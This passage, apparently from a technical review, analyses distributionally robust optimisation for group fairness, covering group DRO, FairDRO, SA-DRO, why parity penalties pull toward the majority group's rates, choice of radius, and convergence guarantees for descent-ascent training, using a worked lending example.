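worst-case loss = e + √( r e (1 − e) )

This worst-case loss rises with e until it reaches 1 at e = 1/(1 + r), and all classifiers with higher error rates tie. At r = 0.25, the lender's two classifiers, with overall error rates of 9.0% and 9.4%, have worst-case losses of 23.3% and 24.0%. The classifier that errs on a quarter of group B still has the lower worst-case loss, whereas under the ball over groups it has the higher one at the same radius.

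Weighting groups avoids the problem because the adversary can no longer put extra weight on errors alone. To give more weight to an error in B, it must give the same extra weight to every correct prediction in B. This raises the weighted error rate only if errors are more common in B than elsewhere, so the result depends on how errors are distributed across groups.

The ranking theorem does not apply to the smooth losses normally used in training. For these losses, Hu and colleagues prove that any point to which training with the single-record ball can converge is also a stationary point of plain training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly misjudged records. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers without directing it toward any particular group. It can still change which classifier a simple model learns, so the theorems do not rule out that weighting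 single records helps a minority in practice.

Their experiment on the Adult data fits the theory. They grouped records by income label, not by sex, and used a radius of 0.5 in relative entropy. Under the worst mix of the two groups, the test error was 30.4% with plain training, 30.4% with the ball over single records and 19.1% with the ball over groups. However, using the ball over groups raised the ordinary test error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

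### FairDRO's penalty within each label class

FairDRO applies the same mathematics separately to each true label. Within label class y, let L_s^y be the loss of group s, and let the group weights q^y lie in a chi-squared ball around equal weights of 1/m, where m is the number of groups. The method minimises the worst-case losses averaged over the label classes:

min over θ of the average over y of [ max over q^y of Σ q_s^y L_s^y(θ) ]

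Putting p_s = 1/m into the earlier identity turns each bracket into

(average of the group losses in class y) + √r SD_y

where SD_y is the standard deviation of those losses with every group counted equally. Because FairDRO allows negative weights, the identity holds at every radius.

Jung and colleagues connect the radius to a measure of unfairness, the difference of conditional accuracy (DCA). DCA is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups for each true label, averaged over the labels. They state in Corollary 1 that FairDRO minimises the average loss plus C √r × DCA, for some constant C between √2 and √2 m.

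That range is wrong. With two groups, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two numbers, so C is 1/2, but the printed range is 1.41 to 2.83. The corollary appears to invert the ratio, since the paper's Proposition 1 correctly places the gap between √2 and √2 m times the standard deviation. That bound implies that C lies between 1/(√2 m) and 1/√2, or 0.35 to 0.71 for two groups, which contains 1/2. The training algorithm never uses C, so the error does not affect it, but the penalty at a given radius is much weaker than the corollary suggests.

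With more than two groups, a single constant may not exist. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% on four groups in every label class, and another has 11%, 11%, 29% and 29%. Both average 20%. FairDRO ranks the first higher at any radius because its standard deviation is smaller, at 7.1 points against 9.0. A penalty on DCA ranks the second higher at any strength because its maximum gap is smaller, at 18 points against 20. FairDRO penalises the standard deviation of group accuracies, which is the same as penalising DCA only when there are two groups.

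FairDRO counts groups equally, so its penalty does not depend on their sizes. With two groups, the penalty is 0.5√r per unit of loss gap. SA-DRO's penalty is √(p_A p_B) √r per unit, which is 0.4√r for an 80/20 split and about 0.1√r when the minority is 1% of the data.

Negative weights remove the protection against levelling down. With two groups and r = 4, the weights are 1.5 on the group with the higher loss and −0.5 on the other. If the groups err on 5% and 25% in each label class, the objective is

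1.5 × 25% − 0.5 × 5% = 35%

A classifier that errs on 25% of both groups has a weighted error of 25%, so FairDRO's objective would favor it, although it helps neither group and makes one much worse off. Jung and colleagues searched radii up to 100, at which the weights are 5.5 and −4.5. In their test on Adult, allowing negative weights cut DCA from 5.8 to 2.0 points but also lowered the worst group's accuracy from 77.4% to 75.6%.

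### When the highest-loss group is the hardest to predict

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it poorly or because its outcomes are hard to predict from the available features. Extra weight helps only in the first case, but the adversary adds weight in both.

If B's right answers in the toy model scatter around 1 with a variance of 0.3, B's loss becomes (1 − θ)² + 0.3, and no prediction can remove the 0.3. Group DRO then predicts 0.65 instead of 0.5, with weights of 0.35 and 0.65, and A's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.42. If the variance were 1, the prediction would be 1, and A would have the largest possible loss only because B is noisy. A radius limits this effect. At r = 0.25, B's weight reaches its cap of 0.4 with or without the scatter, so the prediction stays at 0.4.

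One response is to compare groups by regret instead of loss. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same type could achieve for that group alone. Minimax regret, which Agarwal and Zhang proposed in 2022, makes the largest group regret as small as possible. In the toy model, using regret subtracts the unavoidable 0.3 from B's loss, and the prediction returns to 0.5.

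Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object that regret still treats a unit of loss as equally important in every group, even when some groups have much more to gain from a good model than others. They propose measuring each group's relative improvement:

(baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − best achievable loss)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the mean for everyone. A group's relative improvement is 0 for a model no better than the baseline and 1 for the best possible model for that group. Training maximises the lowest relative improvement of any group. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory, which treats the groups as players who must agree on one model. Multiplying all of one group's losses by a constant leaves the solution unchanged, which is not true of group DRO or regret.

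In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. The non-white group's loss can fall about ten times as far below the baseline as the white group's. Minimax regret achieves 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but leaves white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74% of their possible improvement. Maximising relative improvement gives each group 57% of its possible improvement.

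This approach also has a weakness, because its baseline can build in the imbalance. In the toy model, predicting the overall mean gives 0.2, and any move from there toward B makes A worse off than the baseline. The lowest relative improvement is therefore highest at 0.2, which is also the answer plain training gives. Han and colleagues count it as a benefit that no group does worse than the baseline, but here that guarantee preserves the majority's initial advantage.

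Either measure could replace L_s in the adversary's problem, since the formula for the best weights works for any set of numbers with one per group. The developer would first have to estimate the best achievable loss for each group, usually by training a separate model on that group's data. That estimate is least reliable for small groups, which the method is meant to protect. There is also a case for keeping the plain loss, because a wrongly refused borrower is harmed whether or not a better prediction was possible, and a high unavoidable loss may be a reason to collect better information about that group.

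### Choosing the radius

The most transparent way to choose a radius is to decide how much weight the minority should be able to receive. With two groups, a maximum weight of w for group B requires

r = (w − p_B)² / (p_A p_B)

The radius also determines how much extra average loss a developer would accept to narrow the loss gap. With two groups, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √(r p_A p_B) times the loss gap. At an 80/20 split and r = 0.25, that factor is 0.2, so the lender would accept a rise of up to 0.2 points in the average error for each point the gap narrows. Moving from the first classifier to the second narrows the gap by 13 points and raises the average by only 0.4, well below the 2.6-point limit.

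Hu and colleagues recommend choosing the radius from data. The developer trains with several values, estimates the average loss and σ for each by cross-validation, and picks the radius that gives the preferred combination. But the estimate of σ is noisy when a group is small. Suppose the lender holds back 200 loans, 160 from A and 40 from B, and the true error rate is 20% in both groups. The measured gap would still be about 5.6 points on average, by chance. A developer who raised the radius to close such a gap would lose accuracy without making the classifier fairer.

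Jung and colleagues searched radii from 0.01 to 100. When they needed a single result per method, they took the model with the lowest DCA among those that kept at least 95% of plain training's accuracy. This rule is looser than it sounds because random guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. On COMPAS, plain training reached 63.3%, so the floor was 60.1%, and a model could lose almost a quarter of plain training's advantage over guessing and still qualify.

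Developers who prefer a penalty ζ to a fixed radius can still keep the radius at r by resetting ζ to σ / (2√r) after each pass over the data. If they leave ζ fixed, they should at least record the implied radius σ² / (4ζ²) at the end of training, since how far the weights moved also depends on σ.

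## Why a parity penalty follows the majority group

A penalty on unequal prediction rates pushes a classifier toward one common rate for all groups, but it does not specify which rate. Suppose again that 70% of the lender's group A and 50% of group B would repay, and that the application forms contain enough information to tell exactly who. Plain training can then avoid all mistakes by approving 70% of A and 50% of B. Under demographic parity, the lender must approve the same share c of both groups. Each point of difference between c and a group's repayment rate forces at least one point of error in that group, because the lender has to approve people who would default or refuse people who would repay. The lowest possible average error is

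0.8 |c − 0.7| + 0.2 |c − 0.5|

This is 4% at c = 0.7, 10% at 0.6 and 16% at 0.5. The best common rate is therefore 70%, group A's own rate. Lowering it by one point would add eight mistakes in A and remove only two in B.

The number that minimises a weighted sum of absolute distances is a weighted median. Here, it is the repayment rate at which the groups' proportions, added in order of rate, reach one half. A group with more than half of the data always contains that halfway point, so its rate is the median, however far away the other groups' rates are. This is also why, in the earlier example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a single prediction for everyone matched the larger group's answer.

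If no group has more than half of the data, the common rate may differ from the largest group's rate. For example, if three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the data and have repayment rates of 70%, 50% and 20%, the median is 50%, the rate of the second-largest group.

In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) give the general form for any number of groups and labels. When the features determine the label, the lowest possible error under exact parity is the smallest weighted sum of distances from the groups' label distributions to one common distribution, with the group proportions as weights. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) prove a parallel result for a classifier's scores. When the whole distribution of scores must match across groups, the fewest predictions change if every group's scores move to a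 common centre weighted by group size. If one group has more than half of the data, that centre is that group's original distribution of scores.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Lei and colleagues extend this argument to approximate parity. Let the majority group's share of the data be 1/2 + m, and let the difference of demographic parity (DDP) be at most ε. Their Theorem 1 assumes that a person's features and group together determine the label, and that the learner can choose any classifier that uses both, including one that makes some decisions at random. The classifier with the lowest error then satisfies, for every group s,

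TV(predictions in group s, labels in the majority group) ≤ (1/2 + 1/(4m)) ε

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of rates. With two outcomes, it is the difference between the group's approval rate and the majority's repayment rate.

For an 80/20 split, m is 0.3 and the factor in front of ε is 4/3, so a DDP of at most 0.03 keeps every group's approval rate within 4 percentage points of the majority's repayment rate. A difference of 3 points between two groups' approval rates corresponds to a DDP of 0.06, which gives a bound of 8 points. With the DDP held at 0.03, the bound grows quickly as the majority shrinks, to 9 points at 60/40 and 76.5 points at 51/49.

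The proof has four steps:

1. In each group, the error rate is at least the distance between the group's predictions and its labels. A lender that approves 60% of a group in which 50% would repay must misjudge at least 10% of the group.
2. The limit on DDP keeps each group's predictions within ε/2 of the overall predictions. The average error is therefore at least the weighted average distance from each group's labels to the overall predictions, minus ε/2.
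3. One permitted classifier gives every group the majority's label rates with as few mistakes as possible. Its error is the weighted average distance from each group's labels to the majority's labels. The best classifier cannot have a higher error than this.
4. Let d be the distance between the overall predictions and the majority's labels. Compared with the classifier in step 3, this distance costs the majority (1/2 + m)d and saves the other groups at most (1/2 − m)d in total. The net cost of 2md cannot exceed the ε/2 from step 2, so d is at most ε/(4m). Each group's predictions lie within a further ε/2 of the overall predictions, which gives the bound.

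With two groups and two outcomes, the best classifier keeps B's rate closer to the majority's than the bound requires. It leaves A at exactly 70% and moves B only as far as the constraint requires, which puts B within ε/2 of A's rate. For ε = 0.03, B is within 1.5 points of A, compared with 4 points under the bound.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain training can also favour the majority. In the lender's example, however, the parity requirement causes the whole effect.

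### Other measures of dependence

Many fairness penalties measure the dependence between prediction and group without using DDP. Theorem 2 covers three of them: mutual information, exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI), and maximal correlation. ERMI is the chi-squared divergence between the actual joint distribution of prediction and group and the one they would have if they were independent. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation possible when assigning numbers to the predictions and the groups.

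In the table, k stands for 1/2 + 1/(4m), and the maximal correlation bound is the one for two groups or two outcomes.

| Measure limited to ε | Bound on the average distance | 80/20 split, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, natural logarithms | k √(2ε) | 0.33 |
| ERMI | k max(ε, √ε) | 0.23 |
| Maximal correlation | k max(ε, √ε) | 0.23 |

These bounds are weaker because they shrink only with the square root of ε when ε is small, and because they limit only the average distance across groups, weighted by proportion. In an 80/20 dataset, the minority's distance from the majority's label rates could therefore be five times the bound. Lei and colleagues conclude that the bias could be considerably stronger with DDP than with the other measures. But a weaker upper bound does not prove that the bias itself is weaker. All four measures are zero only when prediction and group are independent,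 so at exact parity they all lead to the majority's rates.

Some of the difference comes from the proof. With two groups and two outcomes, ERMI is the square of the maximal correlation, so a maximal correlation of 0.03 gives an ERMI of 0.0009. The ERMI bound is then 0.04 instead of 0.23.

### When the features do not determine the label

Two applicants with identical forms can have different outcomes, so the assumption behind Theorems 1 and 2 rarely holds for real data. Theorem 3 replaces it with an assumption about the ratio

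P(x given y and s) / P(x given s)

where x is a set of features, y a label and s a group. Learning that an applicant repaid makes some application forms more likely and others less likely. The theorem assumes that it changes the probability of each form by the same factor in every group.

Theorem 4 lets the factor vary between groups within a range whose average width is at most ε/2. It measures dependence as the average distance between each group's predictions and the overall predictions. If this dependence is at most ε, the predictions' average distance from the majority's label rates is at most 2ε(1 + 1/(2m)), which is 0.16 for an 80/20 split and ε = 0.03. Lei and colleagues say they could not check either theorem's assumptions on their datasets, which have too many features.

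With two outcomes, simple algebra shows how restrictive Theorem 3's assumption is. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(y given x and s) / P(y given s). Take an application form that goes with a repayment chance of h in group A. Because the overall repayment rates are 70% and 50%, the same form in B must have 5/7 of that repayment chance and 5/3 of the default chance:

(5/7) h + (5/3)(1 − h) = 1

The only solution is h = 0.7, A's average. The chance of repayment given any form would have to equal the group's average, so the forms would be useless for predicting who repays. The experiments by Lei and colleagues all use two outcomes, so the assumption cannot hold in them if the groups' label rates differ and the features help predict the label.

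The conclusion holds without this assumption if the classifier can use the group. The lender can approve each applicant in A with a probability equal to their repayment chance h, and each applicant in B with probability h + 0.4(1 − h). Both groups then have an approval rate of 70%. In B, the approval probability differs from the repayment chance by 20 points on average, the minimum possible at that rate. This is the classifier that step 3 of the proof requires, and the other steps still hold.

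The choice of loss is a more serious limitation. Theorems 3 and 4 use a loss equal to the distance between the predicted and true probabilities. That loss is lowest when the classifier approves each applicant with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, such as 0.7 for someone with a 70% chance. Those decisions would be wrong 42% of the time, whereas always approving that applicant would be wrong 30% of the time. Lei and colleagues list their focus on this loss as a limitation and leave others, such as cross-entropy, to future work.

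Counting mistakes gives a different result when the labels are uncertain. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate classifier for a given limit on the difference between approval rates. If A would otherwise have the higher approval rate, the lender approves applicants whose repayment chance is above

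1/2 + t / (2 p_A) in group A and 1/2 − t / (2 p_B) in group B

where t is just large enough to satisfy the limit. Each threshold moves in inverse proportion to the group's share, so at 80/20 B's moves four times as far as A's.

For example, suppose that repayment chances are spread evenly between 20% and 100% in A and between 0% and 80% in B. Without a parity requirement, the best threshold is 50% for both groups, and the lender approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B. Exact parity raises A's threshold to 54% and lowers B's to 34%, so the lender approves 57.5% of each group. B's approval rate rises by 20 points and A's falls by 5. The common rate is now a weighted mean of the two original approval rates rather than a weighted median, so it is close to the majority's original rate but not equal to it. It also differs from A's average repayment chance of 60%.

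Lei and colleagues point out that none of the four theorems covers equalized odds. When the features determine the label, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds without making mistakes on either group. Group size can still matter when labels are uncertain. For equal opportunity, Zeng and colleagues derive a formula that moves the threshold further in the group with fewer people who would repay.

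### How the radius changes the common rate

Lei and colleagues state that the bias toward the majority weakens as the radius grows, but they do not derive how the common rate depends on the radius. A short calculation that is not in their paper covers the simplest case, which has two groups, two outcomes, exact parity and features that determine the label. In this case, the radius has no effect until it exceeds a certain size, and then the common rate jumps to the midpoint of the two groups' rates.

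Take any common approval rate between 60% and 70%. Group B has the higher error, so the adversary raises B's weight to the highest value that the ball allows, w. Lowering the common rate by one point adds one point of error in A and removes one in B, which changes the worst-case loss by

(1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w points

If w is below one half, lowering the rate from 70% raises the loss, so the best rate stays at 70%. If w is above one half, lowering the rate reduces the loss until the rate reaches 60%, where both groups have an error of 10%. Below 60%, A has the higher error and the adversary moves weight to A, so lowering the rate further raises the loss. If w is one half, all rates from 60% to 70% give the same loss.

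The switch therefore happens at the smallest radius that allows equal weights, which is 0.5625 for an 80/20 split. Raising the radius from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing, and neither does raising it from 0.6 to 4. The groups' repayment rates affect how far the common rate jumps, but not the radius at which it jumps.

Uncertain labels make the change gradual. In the example with evenly spread repayment chances, both groups are equally hard to predict, and B has the higher error under parity because its threshold has moved further. The adversary raises B's weight, so the two thresholds move by more similar amounts.

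| Radius r | Common approval rate if features determine the label | Common approval rate with evenly spread repayment chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 57.5% |
| 0.0625 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 52.5% |
| 0.5625 | 60% to 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |

In the last column, the bias fades as the radius grows and stops changing once the ball allows equal weights. The fading depends on the minority having the higher loss. If the majority's outcomes are much harder to predict, the adversary gives the majority more weight, and the common rate moves closer to the majority's original rate.

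A smooth loss can also make the change gradual. Suppose again that the features determine the label, but training uses cross-entropy and parity applies to the average predicted probability of repayment instead of the approval rate. The common rate then starts to fall at a radius of about 0.19 and reaches about 60% at 0.51.

Replacing the radius with a price ζ per unit of divergence has a similar effect even when the loss counts mistakes. In the original example the best common rate is

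0.6 + 1.875 ζ

until it reaches 0.7 at ζ ≈ 0.053. Experiments that vary ζ can therefore show a gradual change where a radius would produce a jump. If the groups' repayment rates were further apart, somewhat higher prices would still have an effect, but at an 80/20 split no price above 0.27 can move the common rate at all. This model therefore cannot explain the shift in prediction rates that Lei and colleagues measured at a price of 0.9.

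### The separate jobs of λ and r

The penalty strength λ controls how close the groups' approval rates are to each other, while the radius r influences the level at which they settle. Once the rates are equal, DDP is zero whether the shared rate is 50% or 70%, so raising λ further favors neither. Without a penalty, the lender's perfect classifier has zero loss in both groups, so changing the group weights has no effect on it.

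Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) make the second point more generally in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Balancing the sizes of groups does not make labels independent of group membership. If the lender gave A and B equal weight, 70% of A and 50% of B would still repay. To remove that dependence, the lender would have to weight repayers and defaulters differently within each group, which SA-DRO does not do. Schrouff and colleagues also prove that balancing groups and labels jointly in this way can interfere with a fairness penalty.

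In SA-DRO, the penalty strength λ and the adversary's radius interact more simply. The penalty is λ times the difference between the lender's two approval rates. In plain training with this penalty, moving B's rate one point toward A's adds 0.2 points to the average error and removes λ points of penalty. The rates stay at 70% and 50% if λ is below 0.2, and both become 70% if it is above. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary can raise B's weight to 0.4, so equalizing the rates requires λ above 0.4. At a radius of 0.5625 or more, it requires λ above 0.5. A lender with λ = 0.3 would therefore have equal approval rates without the adversary, but unequal rates after adding it with a radius of 0.25.

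Uncertain labels also make the effect of λ gradual. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further reduction in the difference between approval rates lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. A developer can therefore set λ to reach an acceptable difference and then adjust r, but has to recheck the difference after each change in r.

### Is the midpoint fairer?

The midpoint gives the lowest possible error for the worse-off group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under exact parity the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their true label rates. At least one group must therefore have an error of at least half that difference. For the lender, the total is at least 20 points. The midpoint splits those 20 points equally between the groups, while the majority's rate puts them all on group B. The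 bound does not depend on group sizes, which fits the view that a group should not bear all the errors just because it is small.

The case against the midpoint is that the lender misjudges more people there. At a common rate of 70%, it makes 40 mistakes, all in B. At 60%, it makes 80 in A and 20 in B. Moving to the midpoint would spare 20 people in the minority but misjudge 80 in the majority, so anyone who counts each person equally would keep the majority's rate.

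The kind of mistake also matters. At a 70% approval rate, the 40 mistakes are loans to people in B who will default. Moving to the midpoint would deny loans to 80 people in A who would have repaid, and it would lower the approval rate in both groups. If a loan benefits even someone who may default, neither group gains from the move. Suppose instead that the repayment rates were 50% in A and 70% in B. Using the majority's rate would then deny loans to 40 people in B who would repay, compared with only 20 at the midpoint. The argument for the midpoint is much stronger in this case, because the majority's lower rate keeps creditworthy people in B from getting loans.

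Lei and colleagues describe movement toward the midpoint as reducing an inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others. Such a bias is not necessarily unjust, and removing it may not make the result fairer.

### Should the rates be equal at all?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory", and that the loss of useful predictions can be large. This loss can do serious harm in medicine. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues point out that if a minority group really has a higher rate of postpartum depression, and doctors record the group's cases accurately, reweighting toward equal rates makes the model miss more of those cases, as happened in their simulations.

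The argument for parity is strongest when the recorded labels are wrong. Members of minority groups may have less access to screening, so their cases of depression go unrecorded. Ionescu and colleagues note that the group then appears to have a lower rate of depression than it really does, and that reweighting may partly correct the error. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) applies this idea by modeling the observed labels as biased versions of hidden fair labels that satisfy parity.

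A fairness constraint can sometimes recover the right classifier from biased data. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) study data in which some members of a disadvantaged group are missing and some of its positive labels have become negative. They derive exact conditions under which the best classifier that satisfies parity on the biased data is also the most accurate one on the original data. Their result assumes that the two groups' true rates are equal, so it does not support parity where those rates differ.

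If the true repayment rates are equal, the pull toward the majority's rate may be desirable. Suppose 70% of B would repay, but the records show 50% because the lender wrongly counted some late payments as defaults in B only. Then 70% is the right approval rate for both groups, and parity without the adversary produces it, although the records do not show which of B's supposed defaulters would repay. A large radius could move the common rate to 60%, and the lender would refuse at least 80 people in A and 20 in B who would repay. If the errors were in the majority's records, the majority's rate would be wrong, and the midpoint could be closer to the true rate.

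## Convergence proofs and what they leave out

Lei and colleagues prove no convergence theorem for SA-DRO. Their four theorems describe the most accurate classifier under a limit on unfairness, but do not establish whether alternating descent and ascent will find it. The training problem is a well-studied type of minimax problem, so some guarantees from other work apply. The strength of those guarantees depends on whether the objective is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the group weights.

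A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. Descent on a convex function cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one, and ascent on a concave function cannot get stuck in a local maximum worse than the global one. Without a fairness penalty, the weighted loss Σ q_s L_s is linear in the group weights and therefore concave. Cross-entropy is convex in the parameters of a logistic regression, but not in those of a neural network.

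### Convex losses and averaged models

Write V(θ, q) for the weighted loss. For convex losses, the standard guarantee limits the duality gap

max over q of V(θ̄, q) − min over θ of V(θ, q̄)

where θ̄ and q̄ are the averages of the parameters and the group weights over all T rounds. The first term is the worst-case loss of the averaged model. The second is the lowest loss that any model could achieve against the averaged weights, so no model's worst-case loss can be lower. A gap of 0.01 therefore proves that the averaged model is within 0.01 of the best possible worst-case loss.

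The proof uses regret, which is how much worse a player did on average than with the best single choice in hindsight. For any fixed θ and q,

V(θ_t, q) − V(θ, q_t) = [V(θ_t, q) − V(θ_t, q_t)] + [V(θ_t, q_t) − V(θ, q_t)]

The first bracket, averaged over the rounds, is at most the adversary's regret, and the second, averaged the same way, is at most the learner's. V is convex in θ, so the loss of the averaged model is no higher than the average of the models' losses. The gap is therefore at most the sum of the two regrets.

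Gradient steps keep both regrets small. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss, R the largest distance between two permitted models and M the highest possible loss. With suitable step sizes and two groups, the standard regret bounds give

gap ≤ ( GR + √(r p_A p_B) M ) / √T

This bound assumes that both players update at the same time. SA-DRO updates the model first, which adds at most another GR/√T. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. A smaller radius lowers the bound because it keeps the adversary's weights closer to the observed group proportions. For the lender's 80/20 split, the adversary's part of the bound is 0.2M/√T at r = 0.25 and 0.8M/√T at r = 4.

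Namkoong and Duchi, Mohri and colleagues, and Sagawa and colleagues proved guarantees of this type for their own algorithms. The guarantees apply to the average of the models, whereas SA-DRO's pseudocode returns the last one. The difference can be large. Suppose a model must predict the same number θ between 0 and 1 for everyone. The right answer is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the loss is the distance from the right answer. If group A makes up 80% of the data and group B 20%, plain training picks θ = 0. Group DRO then starts from θ = 0 with a model step of 0.05 and a weight step of 0.1.

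B's weight passes one half after six rounds, and the prediction begins to rise. Once it passes 0.5, A's loss becomes the higher one, but the weights shift back toward A too late to stop the rise. From then on, the prediction swings from about 0 to about 1 and back every 63 rounds. A developer who stopped training near either extreme would have a model with nearly the highest possible loss for one group. The average prediction approaches 0.5, the best answer. With a radius of 0.25, the prediction doesn't swing, because B's weight stops at 0.4 and the prediction stays at 0.

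The last model can also be better than the average. In the earlier example with squared losses and a radius of 0.25, the predictions in the first four rounds were 0.2, 0.275, 0.3375 and 0.369. Their average, 0.295, has a worst-case loss of 0.251. No prediction has a loss below 0.237 under the average of the weights after those rounds, so the gap is 0.014. The last prediction has a worst-case loss of 0.241, just above the minimum of 0.240. A developer with a convex model can therefore compute the worst-case loss of both models and keep the better one.

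Faster methods exist when each round uses all the data. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that extrapolates from the last two gradients instead of using only the latest. Its first theorem shows that, for convex losses with penalties on large parameters and on the divergence of the weights, the method's distance from the solution shrinks by a constant factor every round. The theorem applies to weights on individual records.

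### The cost of more groups

Large datasets usually require sampling, and then the number of groups matters much more. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, study group DRO when an algorithm sees one record at a time. Let m be the number of groups and T the number of records drawn. Leaving out constant factors, the expected excess over the best worst-group loss is at most

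- m √( (G²R² + M² log m) / T ) for the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues
- √( (G²R² + M² m log m) / T ) for GDRO-EXP3, their first algorithm
- √( (G²R² + M² m) / T ) for GDRO-TINF, their second

The table shows roughly how many records each method needs to reach an excess of 0.01 when GR and M are both 1. The counts leave out constant factors, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Groups | Sagawa and colleagues | GDRO-EXP3 | GDRO-TINF |
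|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 3.3 million | 240,000 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 560 million | 4.6 million | 1 million |

The improvement comes from how the algorithms choose records. Sagawa's algorithm samples all groups equally often. The newer ones pick a group with probability q_s, draw a record from it and update the model with that record's gradient. They then raise the group's weight using the record's loss divided by q_s. Dividing by q_s corrects for sampling groups with low weights less often. The idea comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler learns only the payoff of the slot machine just played.

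Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the rate of GDRO-TINF by more than a constant factor. In their hardest case, every group's losses look like fair coin flips, except that one group may have a slightly higher average. Detecting a difference of δ takes about 1/δ² records from that group. Because the algorithm does not know which group to check, it needs about m/δ² records in total for m groups. With ten groups and a difference of 0.01, that is about 100,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

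This limit need not apply to SA-DRO, because it assumes that the adversary can put all the weight on one group. At a radius of zero there is no adversary, so the number of groups no longer matters. The upper bounds also need adjusting, because their proofs require the set of allowed weights to include equal weights. For an 80/20 split, the radius must then be at least 0.5625. This restriction can probably be removed, since the underlying regret bound holds for any starting point. If GDRO-EXP3 started at p and stayed within a chi-squared ball, log(1 + r) would replace log m in its bound.

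In experiments on the Adult dataset, Soma and colleagues trained linear models for two million rounds with six groups defined by race and sex. The excess loss fell roughly as 1/√T for all three algorithms, and the two new ones converged faster. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups. A bound on the expected excess loss still allows a bad result in a single run, and results from the plain EXP3 update varied so much between runs that the researchers had to replace it with a steadier variant.

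### What a proof can promise for a neural network

No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the parameters. Proofs instead aim for a stationary point of the worst-case loss

Φ(θ) = max over q of V(θ, q)

If Φ is smooth, an ε-stationary point is one where the slope of Φ is at most ε. One more small step from there would barely reduce the worst-case loss, but that loss may still be far from its minimum. For example, suppose a network is trained with squared loss and ends in a sigmoid, which converts any score to a probability. If the score for a positive case is −10, the predicted probability is about 0.00005. The loss is almost 1, the highest possible, but its slope with respect to the score is only about 0.0001.

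With a fixed radius, Φ is often not smooth. Its formula L̄ + √r σ has a corner where all the group losses are equal, like the absolute value at zero. In group DRO on the swinging example, Φ is V-shaped, with slopes of −1 and 1 on either side of 0.5. The slope is still 1 at a prediction of 0.501, even though that prediction is almost optimal.

The proofs handle this with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of Φ. Its value at θ is the minimum of Φ(w) + ℓ‖w − θ‖² over all parameters w, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradients change. If the envelope's gradient at θ is small, then θ is close to a nearly stationary point of Φ, though θ itself may not be one. The penalty version of SA-DRO doesn't need this step because, for each model, only one set of group weights maximizes the penalized loss, which makes the worst-case loss smooth.

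Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, proved the central result for objectives that are concave in the adversary's choice. Descent–ascent with full gradients reaches an ε-stationary point in a number of rounds proportional to ε⁻⁶, so halving ε multiplies the rounds by 64. If the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount, the number of rounds is proportional to ε⁻². The slower rate applies to a linear loss over a ball, and the faster rate applies to SA-DRO because it penalizes divergence.

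### Why the model must move more slowly than the weights

In the proof for the slower case, the model's step size is proportional to ε⁴, while the step size for the weights does not depend on ε. The reason is that the learner descends on V(θ, q) for the current weights, although the aim is to lower Φ. The difference between the two is the adversary's shortfall

Φ(θ_t) − V(θ_t, q_t)

For the lender's groups with losses of 0.3 and 0.6, the shortfall at r = 0.25 starts at 0.06 and disappears after three rounds if the model is held fixed. During training the model keeps changing, so the weights have to catch up with group losses that are changing too.

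Let α be the model's step size. Over a block of B rounds, the model moves at most αGB, which adds an amount proportional to αB to the average shortfall. The weights' initial distance from their target adds an amount proportional to 1/B. The best block length is proportional to 1/√α, which leaves an average shortfall proportional to √α.

Each round lowers the smoothed worst-case loss by an amount proportional to αε², as long as the shortfall is no larger than about ε². This requires √α to be proportional to ε², so α must be proportional to ε⁴. The number of rounds is then proportional to 1/(αε²), or ε⁻⁶.

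The swinging example behaves the same way. Reducing the model's step from 0.05 to 0.0005, with the weight step unchanged, cuts the swing from 0.5 on either side of the best answer to about 0.05. The step is 100 times smaller and the swing is 10 times smaller, consistent with square-root scaling. But the model then needs about 1,000 rounds to get near the best answer of 0.5.

The shortfall is easy to monitor because a formula gives the adversary's best weights. If the shortfall stays large, a developer can reduce the model's step size, increase the weights' step size, or update the weights several times per model update.

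### Results from 2025 and 2026

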